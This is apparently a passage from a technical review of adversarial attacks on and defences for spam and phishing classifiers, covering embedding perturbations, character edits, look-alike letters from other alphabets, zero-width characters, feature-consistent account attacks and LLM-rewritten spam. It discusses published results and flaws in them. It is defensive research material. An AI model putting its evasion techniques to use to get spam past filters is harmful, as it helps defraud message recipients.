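Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought adversarial training to text by attacking the embeddings. The standard method makes small changes to many input values, which doesn't suit word features that are nearly all zero. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss L on the original embeddings e.
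2. Compute the gradient ∇L, which shows how fast the loss rises with each number in each embedding.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε: δ = ε·∇L / ‖∇L‖₂
4. Compute the loss again on e + δ, keeping the true label.
5. Treat δ as fixed and update the network to reduce the loss.

Step 3 is the best l2 attack on a linear filter, with the gradient in place of the weights. For a small ε, the attack raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₂, so training penalises the length of the gradient instead of the length of w. But the gradient differs from message to message, so the penalty doesn't act on a single set of word weights.

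Suppose a message has two words with embeddings (0.2, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.1), and the gradient is (3, 0) for the first and (2.4, 3.2) for the second. The whole gradient has an l2 norm of 5. With ε = 0.1, the embeddings move to (0.26, 0.5) and (0.748, 0.164), and the loss rises by about 0.5. Probably no word in the vocabulary has either new embedding. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues offer the method as a regulariser, not a defence. They report that it reduced overfitting and gave the best results at the time on several text benchmarks.

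Switching to an l1 limit would not turn this into a word edit, because the attack would put its whole budget on the entry with gradient 3.2, which is one number in one embedding. Limiting the sum of the l2 lengths of the changes to each word is a closer match to a spammer who edits few words. The best small attack then puts the whole budget on the word with the longest gradient, here the second, and raises the loss by about 0.4, though the changed embedding still needn't match a real word.

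### Embedding attacks and misspelled phishing emails

Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, tested whether training against an l2 attack on the embeddings helps against altered text. The study used DistilBERT, a compact version of the language network BERT, and about 18,650 emails, 61% of them legitimate. Training minimised the ordinary loss plus half the loss under an embedding attack with ε = 0.01. A full-length email had 256 tokens, and DistilBERT represents each token with 768 numbers. If the limit covers the whole email, a change spread evenly moves each number by only about 0.00002. Even if the whole change fell on one token, it would probably be far too small to turn that token into another word.

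A second kind of training inserted, deleted or replaced about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails. The replacements favoured similar-looking characters, such as "0" for "o". The table gives accuracy on test emails with random character changes:

| Training | No changes | 5% of characters | 10% of characters | 20% of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
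| l2 embedding attack | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Character changes | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Most of the protection comes from training on character changes like those in the test. At the test's highest level, the embedding attack raises accuracy by 6 percentage points when added to ordinary training, but by only 1.6 points when added to training on character changes. The network trained only on the embedding attack did no better than a filter that called every email legitimate, which would score about 61%. The ordinary network did worse, so it must have misclassified at least a tenth of the legitimate emails.

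The character changes were random, so these figures don't measure resistance to an attacker who looks for the most damaging edit. Sajad U P acknowledges that the training doesn't fully cover optimised attacks or paraphrasing.

A second test used 39,154 emails from a collection of mainly spam and legitimate mail. With 20% of the characters changed, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 67.6% for the ordinary network and to 95.7% for the one with both kinds of training. Sajad U P calls this a cross-domain test but appears to have retrained both networks on the new collection. If so, the test shows that the method works on other data, but not that a hardened filter stays robust on mail unlike its training data.

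### How one character changes the tokens

A limit on edited characters or words is close to an l1 budget. Such a budget describes the attack well if the filter uses a fixed list of words, because any misspelling of "account" switches off only one feature.

A tokeniser that splits unfamiliar words into fragments makes the effect harder to predict. In Sajad U P's examples, "acount" splits into pieces that include "ac". Deleting one letter from "account" therefore removes one token and adds at least two, which changes at least three entries in a count of tokens. It also shifts every later token by at least one place. If the operator compares the two embedding sequences position by position, nearly every position after the misspelling differs, so the l2 distance is large even though the text is almost the same.

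The standard BERT tokeniser deletes many invisible characters before it splits the text, so a spammer can insert dozens of them without changing any embeddings. Replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same changes only one character, but it can split a familiar word into fragments that rarely appeared in the network's training data.

### Text-message filters under visible and invisible edits

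Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, measured how much the kind of edit matters. They tested three messaging apps, three online spam-detection services and 11 open models from Hugging Face, and trained seven filters of their own. The data came from 67,010 text messages sent between 2012 and 2024. The main test set had 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the attacks used 300 of the spam messages.

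Six of the attacks made visible edits. Five edited characters by inserting a space, by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or by replacing letters with similar symbols such as "@" for "a". The sixth replaced a word with one of similar meaning or use. The attacks could edit only the 500 most common spam keywords, with at most one character changed in each, and had to leave web addresses and contact details intact.

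Three more attacks were meant to be invisible to the reader. One inserted zero-width characters, another replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and the third used control characters that reverse the displayed text. Salman and colleagues sent sample messages to an Android phone and an iPhone to see which edits survived. The first two did, but the sending app corrupted the reversed text, so they treat that attack as unrealistic.

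Several of the systems did poorly even on unaltered messages. The three online services, which their makers designed for email or general text, caught 15%, 31% and 83% of the spam, and the one that caught 83% also blocked 65% of the ham. Salman and colleagues did not run the attacks on these services. The table shows how the apps and some of the models coped. Its last four columns give the share of spam caught:

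| Filter | Ham blocked | Unaltered spam | Inserted spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 4.1% | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 7.9% | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 13.0% | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Most accurate open model | 0.6% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 88.3% | 36.0% |
| Own SVM, word features | 0.3% | 76.8% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
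| Own BERT | 0.3% | 99.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 41.3% |

The SVM caught exactly the same share under both invisible attacks, and between 10.5% and 18.1% under the visible ones. This is expected of a filter that drops any word it doesn't recognise, so a count of edited words describes the attack on it reasonably well.

For BERT, the same count doesn't show the main difference between attacks. BERT caught at least 94% of the spam under every visible attack but only 41.3% when letters were replaced with ones from another alphabet. Invisible characters did little damage, probably because BERT's tokeniser removes them in its cleaning step. An open model based on RoBERTa, whose tokeniser keeps those characters, caught 17.6% of the spam that contained them.

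### Retraining BERT on altered messages

Salman and colleagues then took 10% of the training spam, about 2,100 messages, altered it with all nine attacks and retrained BERT on the enlarged training set. This is one round of the retraining loop, with a fixed list of edits in place of a norm. They also trained a second version on only two of the attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters, to see whether the protection carries over to edits the network has not met:

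| Edit to the spam | Ordinary BERT | Trained on all attacks | Trained on two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Inserted spaces | 94.1% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Inserted letters | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Similar symbols | 96.4% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Replaced words | 97.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
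| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 99.5% | 79.7% |

The second version came within 2.3 percentage points of the first on the visible edits it had not trained on, and sometimes beat it, but it was 19.8 points behind on look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over within a family of edits but much less between families. The evidence for carry-over within a family is weaker than it looks, because ordinary BERT already resisted the visible edits and training could add only a few points. The second version also improved from 41.3% to 79.7% on look-alike letters without having trained on them.

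The altered spam in this test came from attacks made before the retraining, so nobody searched for edits that would get past the new network. The paper also describes the 10% sample as drawn from the training set in one section and from the test set in another. If it came from the test set, the fully retrained network could look better than it is.

That network also caught more altered spam than unaltered spam under seven of the eight attacks. Zhong and colleagues' image classifiers showed a similar pattern when their training had failed. Here the likelier reason is that only spam was altered in training, so the network could learn to treat the edits as signs of spam. That would help against letters from other alphabets, which honest senders seldom mix into English words, but it would be harmful if the network also began to block ham with ordinary typing mistakes. The attack results cover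 only spam, so they don't show whether this happened.

On unaltered ham, the false positive rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. Salman and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of messages are spam, about 14% of the messages the hardened network blocks would be legitimate, compared with about 5% for ordinary BERT. The comparison does not set both filters to the same false positive rate, but the difference in rates could hardly explain the whole gain on look-alike letters.

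The operator could also convert each look-alike letter to its ordinary Latin form before the tokeniser runs, so that the spammer would gain nothing from the swap. Li and Vorobeychik's merged features do the same for synonyms. Salman and colleagues did not test this conversion.

### Combining several filters

An edit that breaks up a word for one tokeniser may leave it whole for another. Salman and colleagues therefore combined filters and blocked a message if any of them classified it as spam. The best small combination used the BERT model trained on two attacks, an LSTM network, and fastText, which builds words from short letter sequences. According to the results table, it detected 88.6% of spam with look-alike letters, compared with 79.7% for that BERT model alone. The paper's text gives the combination's rate as 91.4%.

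The combination blocked 2.94% of unaltered ham. The LSTM alone blocked 2.90%, so it caused nearly all of these errors. If 5% of messages were spam, about 36% of the blocked messages would be legitimate. Using all seven ordinary filters raised the false positive rate to 11.4% and caught 85.0% of the spam with look-alike letters. The BERT trained on every attack caught 99.5% of that spam and blocked only 0.82% of the ham. Combining filters is therefore most useful against edits that the operator hasn't thought of.

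For bank alerts and one-time passwords, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account, Salman and colleagues recommend blocking a message only when a majority or all of the filters agree. This lets more spam through. In their test with look-alike letters, the small combination of three filters caught 48.6% of the spam with a majority vote and 20.6% when all three had to agree.

### Attacks that keep related features consistent

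The norms also describe attacks poorly when a filter uses statistics that depend on one another. A Twitter spammer who deletes posts containing links changes the number of posts, the share with links and perhaps the timing pattern. An l2 attack that adjusts these numbers separately can produce a combination that no real account could have.

Concone, Gaglio and colleagues, in *AdverSPAM*, designed an attack that takes such relations into account. It describes each account by 19 features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and uses a linear filter as a stand-in for the unknown target. The altered account x′ minimises

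λ‖x′ − x‖₂ + (1 − λ)‖x′ − p‖₂

where p is the nearest point to the original account x at a chosen distance beyond the filter's boundary. With λ = 1, the attack makes the smallest change that crosses the boundary. A smaller λ pushes the account further across, which makes it more likely to fool other filters.

The attack must also keep certain pairs of features in line. If two features depend on the same raw data, such as the number of followers, the attack fits a straight line to their values among real spammers:

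|x′ⱼ − (m·x′ᵢ + q)| ≤ margin

Here m and q are the slope and intercept of the line. A close relation is supposed to give a narrow margin, but the published formula sums the squared errors of all the accounts without averaging them, so the margin grows with the size of the dataset. With 4,000 spam accounts and the average error in the paper, the margin would be about 11, far more than the features' whole range. Either the program calculates the margin differently or many of these limits have no effect.

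In one example, the attack mainly lowers mentions per post, from 1 to 0.84, and the average reputation of the account's followers, from 0.75 to 0.2. The spammer could lower the first by reposting some messages without the mention, on the same schedule so the timing features don't change, and the second by buying low-reputation followers. Concone and colleagues describe these steps but leave it to the attacker to carry them out on a real account.

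Against 12 target filters, an average of 97% to 98% of the accounts altered by AdverSPAM passed, depending on the stand-in. DeepFool, the l2 attack from Erdemir and colleagues' tests, got 95% to 100% through, but its average l2 change ranged from 0.57 to 5.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 for AdverSPAM. An earlier attack that used the Mahalanobis distance to account for correlations between features got only 2% to 38% through and disturbed those correlations nearly four times as much as AdverSPAM did. A non-uniform budget based on that distance doesn't require any particular pair of features to stay consistent.

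Adversarial training hardly reduced AdverSPAM's success. Concone and colleagues trained the filters against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps, with limits of 0.1 or less. Even if every feature moved by 0.1, the l2 change would be only 0.44, well below AdverSPAM's average. The result may therefore be due as much to limits that were too small as to the wrong norm.

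### Whether the norm changes which tokens matter

To find out whether the norm affects neural filters as it does linear ones, researchers would have to train the same network design under different norms, set every version to the same false positive rate, and compare the tokens that most affect each version's decisions. Neither Salman and colleagues nor Sajad U P made that comparison.

Sajad U P shows how the decisive tokens changed after training on both embedding attacks and character changes. The example is a fake security alert, in its original form and in two misspelled versions. LIME, which hides some of the words and fits a local linear model to the network's responses, listed the ten most influential tokens each time. "Your" always came first, with 23%, 28% and 29% of the ten tokens' total absolute weight in the ordinary network, and 30%, 42% and 50% in the hardened one. A second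 method, based on Shapley values, also gave "your" a larger share after hardening in the original email.

So the hardened network relied more on a single word in this email, although an l2 penalty on a linear filter discourages relying on a few large weights. Misspellings had less influence on the hardened network, as intended when training on misspelled text. "Acount" lowered the phishing score by 0.24 in the ordinary network and by 0.08 in the hardened one. One email can't establish a general pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the l2 attack and the character changes.

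### Spam rewritten by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole message and keep only the offer and the link. Nearly every word may change, so a limit on word or character edits would have to be about as large as the message to cover this attack, and would then barely restrict the spammer. The spammer needs to preserve the message's purpose, which none of the norms measures.

Sajad U P reports that the hardened phishing filter typically misses carefully targeted or AI-generated emails that avoid obvious trigger words. In one example, a polite note about a subscription renewal asks the reader to open an attachment, and the filter classifies it as legitimate with 71% confidence. Salman and colleagues' closest test to rewriting replaced single keywords. Ordinary BERT resisted this 97.2% of the time, but that result is weak evidence of how it would handle a message in which every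 sentence is new.

A direct test would use a language model to rewrite held-out spam, and a person or a second program to check that each version still makes the same request. The test should also include rewritten ham, because many honest senders now use language models, and a filter that learned to recognise the model's style would block their mail.
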